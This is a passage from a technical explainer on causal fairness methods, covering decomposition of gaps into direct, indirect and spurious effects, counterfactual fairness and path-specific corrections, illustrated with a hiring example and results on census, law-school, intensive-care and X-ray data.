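| The same men, if raters treated them as women | 64.5 | -3 (direct) |
| The same men, if they also had the experience and test scores they would have had as women | 58.5 | -6 (indirect) |
| Women as they are | 57.5 | -1 (spurious) |

The last step replaces one set of people with another, so whatever change remains comes from the confounders. In symbols,

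$$E[Y \mid A{=}1] - E[Y \mid A{=}0] = DE_{0,1} - IE_{1,0} - SE_{1,0}$$

The subscripts show the direction of each change. The direct effect goes from 0 to 1, but the other two effects go from 1 to 0, so the formula subtracts them. In this example, those two are +6 and +1. Software that uses this convention may therefore print a positive number for an effect that harms women.

These direct and indirect effects, unlike the natural effects, are averages over one group, in this case the men. Plečko and Bareinboim show why that matters with the example of a start-up that prefers men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. The two age groups are the same size, so the natural direct effect is zero. Most of the women who apply are in the younger group, so the direct effect for women is a disadvantage of nearly 4 points. The analyst sees the full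 20 points only by separating the age groups.

A company accused of discrimination can also use subgroups in its defence. In another of their examples, the direct effect at a company is 9.2 points against women overall, but the company argues in court that it is mostly concerned with highly educated applicants. The effect is zero among applicants with more than 20 years of education. That figure is accurate, but it does not cover the great majority of the women who applied.

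### The Fairness Cookbook

Plečko and Bareinboim turn these measures into a procedure for checking a dataset, the Fairness Cookbook.

1. Sort the variables into the four boxes of the standard fairness model, and ask whether there are hidden common causes between the boxes. If there are, the standard formulas may not apply.
2. Decide which boxes count as business necessity: the confounders, the mediators, both or neither.
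3. Calculate the direct effect and its 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, there is evidence of disparate treatment. If it doesn't, repeat the test within subgroups such as age groups, in case opposite effects cancel.
4. Calculate the indirect and spurious effects and their intervals. For each one that business necessity does not cover, an interval that excludes zero is evidence of disparate impact.

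The intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. A free R package, faircause, does this calculation, and Plečko and Bareinboim publish worked examples, including one that runs from Python.

They apply the procedure to US census data from 2018, in which male employees earn about $14,000 a year more than female employees. The confounders are age, race and nationality. The mediators are marital and family status, education, and information about the job.

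| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | -$1,675 | ± $955 |

The analyst in the example does not regard pay differences due to age, race and nationality as discriminatory, so the spurious effect needs no test. The intervals for the other two effects exclude zero. The three estimates add up to $13,431, which is close to the rounded gap. But the formula above subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781. The spurious figure probably already has its sign reversed, so a reader could easily misjudge whom the confounders favour.

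The $9,980 is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than its narrow interval suggests. A direct effect includes every influence of sex that does not pass through a recorded mediator. If women more often work in lower-paying firms and the data do not identify the firm, the resulting pay gap counts as direct. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not remove this problem.

The Cookbook also evaluates the mediators as a group. For the hiring company, it would report 3 points as direct and 6 as indirect, and it could not produce the group's 7.

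### Reports written by a language model

In April 2026, Berarducci and colleagues released FairMind, a tool that automates most of this. The user uploads a dataset and names the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. The software estimates the probabilities in the mediation formula and calculates the effects. It then sends the results, without the data, to the language model GPT-5 mini, with instructions to write a report under fixed headings, invent no numbers, and end by stating which group does worse and whether the gap is mainly direct, indirect or spurious.

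The researchers compared this with giving a language model the raw data, using records of 395 school students. The sensitive attribute was gender, the outcome was passing an exam, and the mediator was study time. Given the raw data, the model calculated the total effect incorrectly and drew a wrong conclusion about study time. It also used 15,150 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 5,673 for FairMind. This is one comparison on one small dataset, and a model that writes and runs its own code would probably avoid the arithmetic errors. FairMind would still have the advantage of keeping personal records away from the language model.

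FairMind also handles attributes with more than two values by averaging over pairs of groups. In census data on income, the total effects for six pairs of racial groups range from -12.6 to +9.5 percentage points, but their average is 0.6. Berarducci and colleagues warn that such averages can hide important disparities and suggest also looking at the individual pairs.

### Gaps that change over time

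Some outcomes are a length of time, such as how long a patient survives. Records of these outcomes are incomplete, because many patients are still alive when the data end. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) extends the three-part split to this case. The method first uses the attribute, confounders and mediators to estimate each patient's probability of surviving past a given day. It then treats that probability as the outcome and splits the gap between groups, and repeats this for every day of interest. The first step assumes that, among patients with the same recorded variables, the time at which a record is cut off is unrelated to when the patient would have died. This is reasonable if records are cut off only because someone extracted the data on a certain date.

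Plečko studied 249,958 patients in Australian intensive care units, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. The confounders were age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators were the diagnosis, the severity of illness and whether the admission was planned. The survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients grew for the first three weeks, then shrank, and after day 80 its confidence interval included zero.

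The small gap combined larger effects in opposite directions. Indigenous patients arrived with more severe acute and chronic illness, and this indirect effect lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points after 50 days and by more later. That is a large effect, given that fewer than 10% of all patients died. The direct and spurious effects both favoured Indigenous patients, and the spurious effect probably did so because they were younger. Someone who looked only at the overall gap at six months could conclude that there was nothing to investigate.

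Small gaps also make percentages misleading. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) propose measuring the share of the total gap that direct discrimination explains. This share is easy to understand when all the parts of the gap have the same sign, but otherwise it can be negative or far above 100%, and it is undefined when the gap is zero.

The same records show when patients returned to intensive care, but death prevents a return, and hidden frailty makes both death and readmission more likely. Plečko therefore had to assume how strongly time to death and time to readmission are correlated, and tried three values. Indigenous patients had more readmissions, but the intervals for the direct effect were too wide to draw a firm conclusion about its size.

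### Mediators in the wrong box

Treating a mediator as a confounder is probably the most damaging mistake. If the hiring company did this with experience, its 9-point gap would split into 3 points direct, 2 indirect and 4 spurious, instead of 3 direct and 6 indirect. A company that considers spurious effects harmless would then dismiss 4 points that its own trainee scheme may have caused.

Two of FairMind's examples use the Adult census data, with gender as the attribute and income as the outcome. In the first, education is the confounder and weekly working hours the mediator, and about 16 of the gap's 19 points are direct. In the second, the confounders are native country and "relationship", a person's role in the household, and the mediators are working hours and occupation. In this example, 97% of the gap is spurious, almost all of it through relationship, and Berarducci and colleagues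 conclude that it shows no substantial discrimination.

But the values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", so a person's sex partly determines it and it can't be a confounder. The 97% therefore results from how the variables were sorted and isn't evidence that women and men receive equal treatment. FairMind does not instruct the language model to check how the user sorted the variables, so its report would present such a result with confidence. When the spurious effect is large, someone should check whether the attribute could have influenced each confounder.

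The intensive care study raises a similar doubt. Being Indigenous may affect how early in life a person becomes seriously ill, even though it does not change anyone's age. If so, Indigenous patients are younger at admission partly because their health is worse, and the apparent advantage in the spurious effect comes partly from that disadvantage. Plečko names two other threats, genetic variation and living in a remote area, which may influence several of the variables at once.

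### Dividing an effect among several variables

People often want to know how much each variable contributes to a gap. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate that the gap in the Broward County reoffending predictions includes an indirect effect of 5.3 percentage points and a spurious effect of 4.3. They then imagine a judge who allows age, prior offences and the degree of the charge to be used, but not sex or juvenile offences. Each effect combines variables the judge allows with variables the judge doesn't, so neither figure shows how much of the gap comes from the disallowed ones.

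FairMind divides an indirect effect by switching the mediators one at a time, in causal order, from the values they would have under $A = 0$ to those under $A = 1$. Later mediators respond to changes in earlier ones. The contributions always add up to the whole indirect effect. In the hiring example, switching experience first lowers the rating by 4 points, 2 directly and 2 by lowering the test score. Switching the test score afterwards lowers the rating by another 2. An analyst who mistakenly put the test first would get 4 points for the test and 2 for experience.

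The path $A \to M \to T \to Y$ causes the difference, because its 2 points are counted under whichever variable comes first. An analyst who doesn't know the arrows inside the mediator box can't know which order is right. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other given the attribute and the confounders. They have no such guarantee for confounders. Where the order is uncertain, the analyst can report the figures for each plausible order or for each path separately, as in the table at the start of this section.

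### Small samples

The parts of a gap are usually harder to estimate than the gap itself. Suppose the hiring company has 100 applicants, half of them women, and the noise term in the rating has a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval for the whole gap is about -9 ± 2.1, so women clearly get lower ratings. The interval for the direct effect is -3 ± 4.8, which includes zero. Estimating the direct effect requires comparing women and men with the same experience and test score, and few applicants match on both. With 1,000 applicants, the interval for the direct effect would shrink to ± 1.5.

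With 100 applicants, the data are compatible with no direct penalty and also with a penalty of more than 7 points. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that the raters applied no direct penalty. The heart-failure study had the same problem with its 299 patients.

FairMind's published examples give no intervals, and the tool can also distort results when data are thin. To avoid probabilities of zero, it smooths the data by adding one imaginary record for every possible value of a variable in each combination of that variable's causes. With many variables there are thousands of combinations, and the imaginary records can outnumber the real ones in most of them. This probably explains why the raw income gap is about 19 points in one of the Adult examples and 17 in the other, when it should be the same in both because it depends only on sex and income. A quick check for this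 distortion is to compare the tool's raw gap with the simple difference between the two groups' averages.

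## Removing the whole effect of the sensitive attribute

Suppose the hiring company trains a model on its past ratings to rate new applicants. If the model predicts those ratings accurately, it will rate women 9 points lower than men on average, as the raters did. The company's group has marked three of the four paths behind this gap as unfair and accepted $A \to T \to Y$ over one member's objection. If the group instead upholds the objection, sex must not influence the model's predictions along any path.

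Kusner and colleagues call a predictor with this property counterfactually fair. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the prediction and $X$ everything recorded about a person apart from $A$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record $x$, every prediction $y$ and every pair of groups $a$ and $a'$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A=a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A=a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

Both sides concern the same person with the same actual record. The left side gives the prediction for her as she is, and the right side gives the prediction had she belonged to the other group. The definition uses probabilities because a record does not always determine a person's noise terms. It applies to individuals because the average effect could be zero even if half of the people were disadvantaged by their sex and the other half benefited.

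### The three steps for one applicant

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. We can illustrate them with the applicant from the first section, a woman with 9 years of experience and a test score of 66.

1. Abduction: infer her noise terms from her record. As before, they are $U_M = 1$ and $U_T = 2$.
2. Action: set $A$ to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
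3. Prediction: recompute everything that follows. Her experience becomes $10 + 1 = 11$ years, her test score $50 + 22 + 2 = 74$, and her rating $20 + 11 + 37 = 68$.

A model that copied the raters' equation would predict 59 for her as a woman and 68 as a man, so it would not be counterfactually fair. Because the equations are linear, the difference is 9 points for every applicant.

### A predictor that passes

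Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that $A$ does not cause, either directly or through other variables. The action step changes $A$, and the change can spread only along chains of arrows that start at $A$. A variable that no such chain reaches keeps the same value, because its causes and noise term do not change. The predictor therefore receives the same inputs and gives the same output. If the actual record leaves some noise terms uncertain, the analyst infers one distribution for them from that record and uses it on both sides of the equation.

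Sex influences everything the hiring company has recorded, so only the noise terms are left. Substituting the equations for experience and test score into the equation for the rating gives

$$Y = 65 - 9A + 2U_M + 0.5U_T + U_Y$$

With equal numbers of women and men, the best prediction that uses only $U_M$ and $U_T$ is $60.5 + 2U_M + 0.5U_T$. The applicant gets 63.5, and she would have got the same prediction if she had been a man.

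The company can calculate this prediction from an applicant's record, because the noise terms are functions of sex, experience and test score. Written that way, it is

$$\hat{Y} = 15.5 + M + 0.5T + 6A$$

This predictor uses the applicant's sex and gives a woman 6 points more than a man with an identical record. The definition allows this because it compares each person with their own counterfactual, and a woman and a man with identical records have different noise terms. Nine years of experience, for example, is a year above the average for women but a year below the average for men. The 6 points may still look like discrimination against men. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden US employers to adjust the scores of employment tests by sex, and a court might apply that rule here.

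### Three levels of assumption

The predictor above depends on knowing the structural equations. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not cause. The analyst needs to know which these are and nothing more, but in many problems there are few or none.
- Level 2 adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded ones with some randomness. The analyst chooses them using knowledge of the subject and estimates their likely values from each record.
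- Level 3 assumes that each recorded variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term, as in the hiring example. The record then determines the noise terms exactly.

Their training algorithm, FairLearning, takes the causal model as an input. For each person in the training data, it draws several possible values of the hidden variables, given that person's record, and makes one copy of the record for each draw. It then fits an ordinary model, such as a regression, that predicts $Y$ from the hidden variables and any recorded variables that $A$ does not cause. For a new person, it draws values again and averages the predictions. Kusner and colleagues leave checking the causal model to the analyst and warn that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable.

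### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influence both the exam score and the grades, so Level 1 had no variables to use. Their Level 2 model has one hidden variable, knowledge, which influences the exam score and all the grades. For Level 3, they predicted the exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, and used the prediction errors as inputs. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error, on students held out from training.

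| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, exam score, earlier grades | 0.873 |
| Unaware | exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | the parts of exam score and grades that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

The two fair models predict less accurately, and the one with stronger assumptions does better of the two.

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was the true one. They generated artificial students from it, first with the recorded race and sex and then with one of these changed, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because the fitted Level 2 model has only a weak link from sex to grades and exam scores. The unaware model showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. The experiment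 shows how unfair the full and unaware models are if the Level 2 model is right, but it could not test whether the Level 2 model is right. In an appendix, they defend this approach as normal practice for a new method.

A test can still show that part of a causal model is wrong. If the Level 3 equations are correct, the noise terms, and therefore the predictions, are independent of race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiment and found that the Level 3 predictions clearly differed between the four combinations of race and sex (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The estimated noise in the entrance exam score differed even more clearly. The additive equations therefore don't fit these data, and the Level 3 predictor would be fair only if those equations were correct. The Level 2 predictions passed the same test.

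### Red cars and aggressive drivers

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs can create unfairness where there was none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars, without considering race, will overcharge that group.

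Suppose aggressiveness $U$ has variance 1, $A$ is 1 for half of the drivers, the preference for red cars is $X = A + U$, and the accident rate is $Y = U$. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone gives a weight of 0.8, so a member of the group pays 0.8 units more than an equally aggressive driver from outside it. A regression on both $X$ and $A$ gives the prediction $X - A$, which equals $U$. The insurer therefore has to know a driver's race to tell whether a red car is a sign of aggression.

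Adding the attribute works here only because race has no influence on accidents. In the hiring example, a regression on sex, experience and test score would reproduce the raters' equation, including the $-3A$. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem with arrest records. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, and past segregation influenced who lives there, the predictions of a model that uses race and neighbourhood to predict arrests will include the effects of both the patrols and the segregation.

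### Effects that cancel

Counterfactual fairness concerns the total effect of the attribute, which can be zero because separate effects cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that bases salaries on performance. Women perform one unit better than men on average, and each unit of performance adds one unit of pay. The executive who sets the salaries also adds one unit for men because of a subconscious bias. The two differences cancel, so any employee would have had the same salary if they had been of the other sex. The salaries therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness, even though the executive pays a woman one unit less than a man who performs equally well.

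Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that the example contains no predictor. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, says that the definition is for choosing what information a new predictor may use, but that Plečko and Bareinboim apply it to an existing outcome. A counterfactually fair predictor of these salaries would use only the noise term in performance.

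But that predictor treats women no better. Men perform worse on average, so a man's noise term is one unit higher than that of a woman who performs equally well, and the predictor gives him one unit more, just as the executive does. Silva answers that anyone who dislikes this result should not have chosen to remove the influence of sex on performance, and should instead use a path-specific version of the definition, which the next section covers. That seems right, but it means a company has to look at the separate paths before adopting the original definition, even when the total effect is zero.

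Silva thinks another criticism is better motivated. Suppose a business owner is more likely to default on a loan because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair predictor leaves out this added risk, but the risk is real, and an owner who defaults is left with the debt. Silva suggests spreading the risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, and using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases.

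### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which needs no causal model. They give a proof for each direction.

The first proof shows that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. If the predictor uses only noise terms, and these are independent of $A$, its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The hiring company's fair predictor, for example, averages 60.5 for both women and men. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same for the Berkeley admissions, assuming no hidden common causes. By this definition, Berkeley was unfair if sex influenced the choice of department, even if every committee ignored sex.

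Silva replies that this direction holds only in a special case. In the earlier hiring example with a confounder, raters gave 5 points to applicants from the company's home city, where a larger share of the men than of the women lived. Sex does not cause where anyone lives, so a counterfactually fair predictor may also add those 5 points. Men would then average 1 point more than women, and demographic parity would fail.

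The second proof is more contentious. It takes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treats its output as the estimate of a hidden variable. A new predictor then returns that hidden variable. Since $A$ does not cause the hidden variable in this model, the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter call this a trivial modification and acknowledge that it lets them choose the causal model.

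Silva objects that calling a number a hidden cause does not make it one. In the hiring example, for instance, the data may fit two equations for women's experience equally well, as in the previous section: $8 + U_M$ and $8 - U_M$. Under the second equation, the applicant's 9 years mean that $U_M = -1$, so as a man she would also have had 9 years, and a test score of 70. The predictor $15.5 + M + 0.5T + 6A$ gives her 63.5 as a woman but would have given her 59.5 as a man. It still satisfies demographic parity, because the data have not changed, but it is no longer counterfactually fair. Plečko and Bareinboim use a similar pair of equations to show that a predictor can be counterfactually fair under one model but not under another with the same graph and data. They prove that when there is a mediator, the data and the graph are never enough to compute the effects that the definition relies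 on.

Silva is right that the two criteria differ. An applicant who asks how the company would have treated her as a man wants an answer based on how she came to have her record, and she cannot get one from a model built to make the predictor pass. But the difference lies in assumptions that no data can test. In practice, when there is no confounder, an auditor can check demographic parity but has to accept the rest untested.

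Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for simpler methods on practical grounds. One of their methods ranks each person's score within their own group, then replaces it with the score at the same rank in the whole population. On the law-school data, its RMSE was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the Level 2 predictor and 0.908 for the Level 3 predictor that failed the parity test. The method also preserves the order of the unadjusted scores within each group, whereas the causal predictors change it.

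*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, May 2026) studies a Level 2 setting in which a student has a hidden ability that is independent of sex. In the paper's version of the counterfactual, the student keeps her ability, but chance influences on her record, such as a noisy neighbour on the day of her homework, are redrawn. The paper proves that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability. This is stricter than overall parity. A predictor that ranked men by ability and women in reverse order could satisfy overall parity but would fail the stricter condition at almost every level of ability.

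### Methods that need no supplied graph

If the causal graph is wrong, the sensitive attribute can still influence the predictions. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race influences education, education influences salary, and salary influences which car a person buys. If an analyst reverses the arrow between salary and car, the car seems free of race's influence, so the "fair" predictor of salary will use it.

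Ma and colleagues therefore built a method that needs no graph from the user, though they accept that counterfactual fairness is "in principle impossible" without any causal model. They assume nothing causes the sensitive attribute, and the true causes of the outcome predict it equally well in every group. The second assumption fails for the hiring company. Women get 3 points less than men with the same experience and test score, so the relationship between these causes and the rating differs by sex. A method that relies on this assumption is poorly justified wherever there is direct discrimination.

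Newer methods replace the graph with a very large number of artificial ones. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. Each causal model generated an outcome twice, once normally and once without the arrows leading out of the sensitive attribute. The transformer learned to predict the second outcome from the normal data. It makes the same kind of prediction on a new dataset, and the user only has to specify which column is the sensitive attribute.

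On the law-school data, changing a student's race altered FairPFN's predicted probabilities by less than 0.05. On the Adult census data, the largest difference was nearer 0.2. Robertson and colleagues computed these differences from graphs they had assumed, so the evaluation still needs a causal model even though the method does not. FairPFN also handles only one binary attribute at a time. When it removed the effect of race, its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of an ordinary model. The attribute must also have no causes of its own. Otherwise, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier, and a user could easily miss this because the output looks the same.

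*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses similar training to predict counterfactuals in general. Several graphs may fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals for the same person, so the network averages over the graphs and reports a range of answers. In a fairness audit, a range would show the uncertainty better than a single number. CAFE assumes that the data contain every relevant variable and that the noise terms are independent and additive. These assumptions rule out hidden common causes, such as motivation, and the equation $8 - U_M$. The weight each graph gets depends on the synthetic models that Han and colleagues chose for training.

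Generali Lince and colleagues also offer a method for correcting an existing model's output without retraining it. It ranks a student among those of the same sex and similar ability, then assigns the average of the scores at that rank in each group. They prove a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many students. The method needs a known formula for calculating ability from a student's record and sex, but not a complete causal model. Finding such a formula may be as hard as drawing the graph.

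The simplest of the recent methods, *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026), runs a trained model twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and averages the two predictions. It leaves the other inputs unchanged, on the assumption that any unfair influence appears directly in the prediction. It therefore does not achieve counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. If the hiring company's model copied the raters' equation, the applicant would get the average of 59 and 62, which is 60.5. If she had been a man, with 11 years of experience and a test score of 74, she would have got 66.5. The method removes the direct effect of 3 points but leaves the other 6.

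Averaging does work if the second prediction uses the counterfactual record. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* lists a method that does this, weighting the two predictions by how common each group is. The applicant's two predictions, 59 and 68, average to 63.5, the same as the result from the predictor built from her noise terms. But the company needs the structural equations to calculate the 68.

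## Removing only the effect along unfair paths

The company's group accepted the path $A \to T \to Y$, so a predictor that removes the whole effect of sex removes more than the group asked. Chiappa and Gillam define a weaker requirement, path-specific counterfactual fairness, under which a person's prediction must be the same as it would have been had the sensitive attribute differed only along the unfair paths.

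An analyst can cancel the unfair influence by choosing suitable weights, limit the unfair effect during training, or correct each person's record before making a prediction. We can compare these methods on the same applicant as before, a woman with 9 years of experience and a test score of 66. The raters' equation gives her 59.

### Cancelling the influence with weights

Suppose the company labels the test a resolving variable. Sex may then influence the prediction through the test, but not directly or through experience alone. Kilbertus and colleagues find suitable weights by imagining an intervention on the resolving variable. If test scores no longer depended on sex, sex could still reach the prediction $20 + M + 0.5T$ through experience, which would cost women 2 points. Adding $2A$ cancels this:

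$$\hat{Y} = 20 + 2A + M + 0.5T$$

The applicant gets $20 + 2 + 9 + 33 = 64$.

This correction needs sex as an input. Without it, the company could cancel the influence only by giving experience no weight. Kilbertus and colleagues show that dropping a feature can also remove influence that people had accepted, because a resolving variable may act through that feature.

The 64 also depends on keeping the raters' weights of 1 and 0.5. The published procedure instead fits the weights to the training data, under the constraint that the weight on $A$ is twice the weight on $M$. With equal numbers of women and men, the best fit gives the test a weight of 1.09 and experience a weight of -0.18. Women's average prediction is then 8.7 points below men's, although the paths through the test account for only 4 of the raters' 9 points. As in the earlier regression that left out sex, the larger weight on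 the test score restores most of the influence that the constraint blocked along other paths. The applicant's prediction is now 60.3. There is still no unresolved discrimination under the definition, because all of the influence passes through the test.

Kilbertus and colleagues have a similar procedure for proxies. If the company labels experience a proxy, intervening on experience must not change the prediction. One more year of experience adds 2 points to the test score, which adds 1 point to the prediction, so the weight on experience must be -1. The prediction then depends only on $T - 2M$, and the applicant gets no credit for her extra year. The coefficient 2 must be the causal effect of experience on the score. A regression of test score on experience alone gives 3, because women have less experience and also score lower for other reasons.

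### Limiting the effect during training

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser treat the data as a sample from an unfair world. They look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to that of the data among those in which the path-specific effect lies between two chosen bounds. Setting both bounds to zero removes the effect. The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, with the bounds as a constraint.

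A new applicant still comes from the unfair world, which *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes as a key difficulty of the method. Her 9 years of experience already reflect the old trainee scheme, so entering her record into the fair-world model would reintroduce the unfair influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the variables that carry that influence. The prediction uses her sex and any confounders, but replaces her own experience and test score with the values the model expects.

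With $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ marked as unfair, the averaging covers both experience and the test. Chiappa and Gillam point out that it has to include the test even if the arrow from experience to the test is unconstrained, because the applicant's score of 66 includes the effect of her shorter experience. Suppose the constrained fit sets the coefficients on the two unfair arrows to zero. The prediction is then 63 for every woman and 65 for every man. The applicant has a year more experience than the average woman and scored 2 points better than expected, but neither affects her prediction. The company could not use these predictions to choose between two women.

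The constraint also limits only the average effect, so unfair effects on different people could cancel out. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) derives formulas for the most accurate predictor under such constraints. These formulas make the constraints easier to apply with flexible models, but the constraints still do not guarantee fairness for each individual.

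An effect may not be identifiable, for example if unobserved motivation influences both experience and the rating. In such cases, Nabi and Shpitser would rather have no correction for now than an improvised one that may leave discrimination in place.

### Correcting the applicant's record

Chiappa and Gillam keep the individual information by correcting the mediators. Starting from the applicant's noise terms, $U_M = 1$ and $U_T = 2$, they recompute her record with $A = 0$ on the unfair arrows only:

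$$M = 10 + 1 = 11$$

$$T = 50 - 4 + 2 \times 11 + 2 = 70$$

$$\hat{Y} = 20 + 11 + 0.5 \times 70 = 66$$

The $-4$ stays in the second equation because the group accepted the arrow from sex to the test. In a linear model, the result is the same as adding the 7 points that the group judged unfair back to the original prediction of 59. If the group upheld the former applicant's objection, it would remove the $-4$ as well, and the prediction would rise to 68.

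The difference between the ratings of 64 and 66 comes from the labels. If the test were labelled a resolving variable, the analyst would use 11 years of experience in the rating equation but leave her test score at 66, which gives a rating of $20 + 11 + 33 = 64$.

### When the model is wrong

The correction depends on the equations being accurate. Suppose the trainee scheme left older women 3 years of experience behind men of the same age, and younger women 1 year behind. An analyst who assumes the same effect for all women, and has data on equal numbers of older and younger women, will estimate 2 years and add 2 to every woman's record. An older woman's corrected experience is then a year lower than she would have had as a man, and a younger woman's is a year too high. The model has counted part of the effect of sex as individual noise, and because the correction preserves noise terms, that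 part remains in the prediction.

Chiappa and Gillam also extend the method to non-linear relationships. Neural networks replace the linear equations, and each variable that needs correcting gets a hidden variable representing the part of its value specific to the person. Another network estimates which values of the hidden variables are plausible given a person's record. To make a prediction, the software draws several hundred such values, recomputes the record for each with the attribute changed along the unfair paths, and averages the results.

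During training, a penalty pushes the hidden variables to have the same distribution in both groups. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Kusner and colleagues also infer hidden variables but impose no such penalty. In an artificial example, Chiappa and Gillam show that without the penalty, a hidden variable can absorb the effect of the attribute, even when the model assumes the two are independent.

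A small discrepancy doesn't prove that the correction is right for each person. The two equations for women's experience from the previous section, $8 + U_M$ and $8 - U_M$, would both pass this check.

### Results on three datasets

To test their method against a known target, Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley admissions data to favour men, which added a direct path from sex to the decision. A model that used sex and department predicted 71.6% of decisions correctly, and one that used only the legitimate influence of department predicted 67.9%. Their method, set to remove the direct path, reached 67.1% on 1,026 test records. Passing the data through hidden variables therefore put its accuracy less than a percentage point below that of the department-only model.

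The experiment on the Adult census data removed the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. The penalty applied only after the first 5,000 training steps. The last column shows how much the hidden variable for marital status still differed between women and men.

| Training steps | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Discrepancy (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
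| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 610.9 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 6.7 |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 3.2 |

The 81.7% in the first row is misleading, because the hidden variable still carried a lot of information about sex. Between 8,000 and 15,000 steps, it carried little, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. Further training did not clearly reduce the discrepancy, but it lowered accuracy to that of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether this was an unavoidable result of making the groups alike or a fault of the penalty they used. A company using the method would have to decide when to stop training.

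For comparison, they report 72% accuracy for Nabi and Shpitser's constrained method on the same data, against 82% without the constraint. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always guessing the lower income would be more accurate than the constrained method. Averaging over the mediators removed most of the information in the records that was useful for predicting income.

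The third dataset contains 1,000 German loan applicants. The correction was meant to remove the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, housing and the applicant's checking account. Accuracy was 76.0% with and without the correction. The test set had only 300 people, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

### Medical images and continuous attributes

An X-ray has no column for experience or marital status that an analyst could correct, and estimating the probability of whole images would take far too much data. Tian, He and colleagues (2024) use a simpler condition in *SPARC*. In their graph, a patient's sex influences the image both through the disease and in other ways. They accept only the influence through the disease as fair, and prove that the unfair effect is zero if, among patients with the same diagnosis, the image contains no information about sex.

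To approach this condition, one network adds a mask to each image, while another is trained to predict the patient's sex from the masked image and the diagnosis. The two networks are trained against each other, and another term in the objective preserves diagnostic accuracy. The table compares an ordinary model with SPARC on two collections of chest X-rays and one lung cancer dataset. The gap is the percentage-point difference between women and men in the share of positive cases the model detects.

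| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SPARC | Gap, ordinary | Gap, SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 85.5% | 84.3% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| CheXpert | 85.9% | 85.8% | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| TCGA-LUAD | 98.5% | 97.9% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

SPARC had smaller gaps than the four other fairness methods in the comparison, but the X-ray models were weak. With SPARC, they scored only 62% and 65% on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Guessing would score 50%.

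Tian and colleagues monitor progress with equalized odds, which their condition guarantees. However, a model that satisfies equalized odds can still have the unfair effect. They also checked the method on synthetic data, where they could compute the effect. SPARC applies only when the graph shows the predicted outcome affecting the inputs, as a disease affects an X-ray. The hiring company could not use it, because a rating does not affect the test score that came before it.

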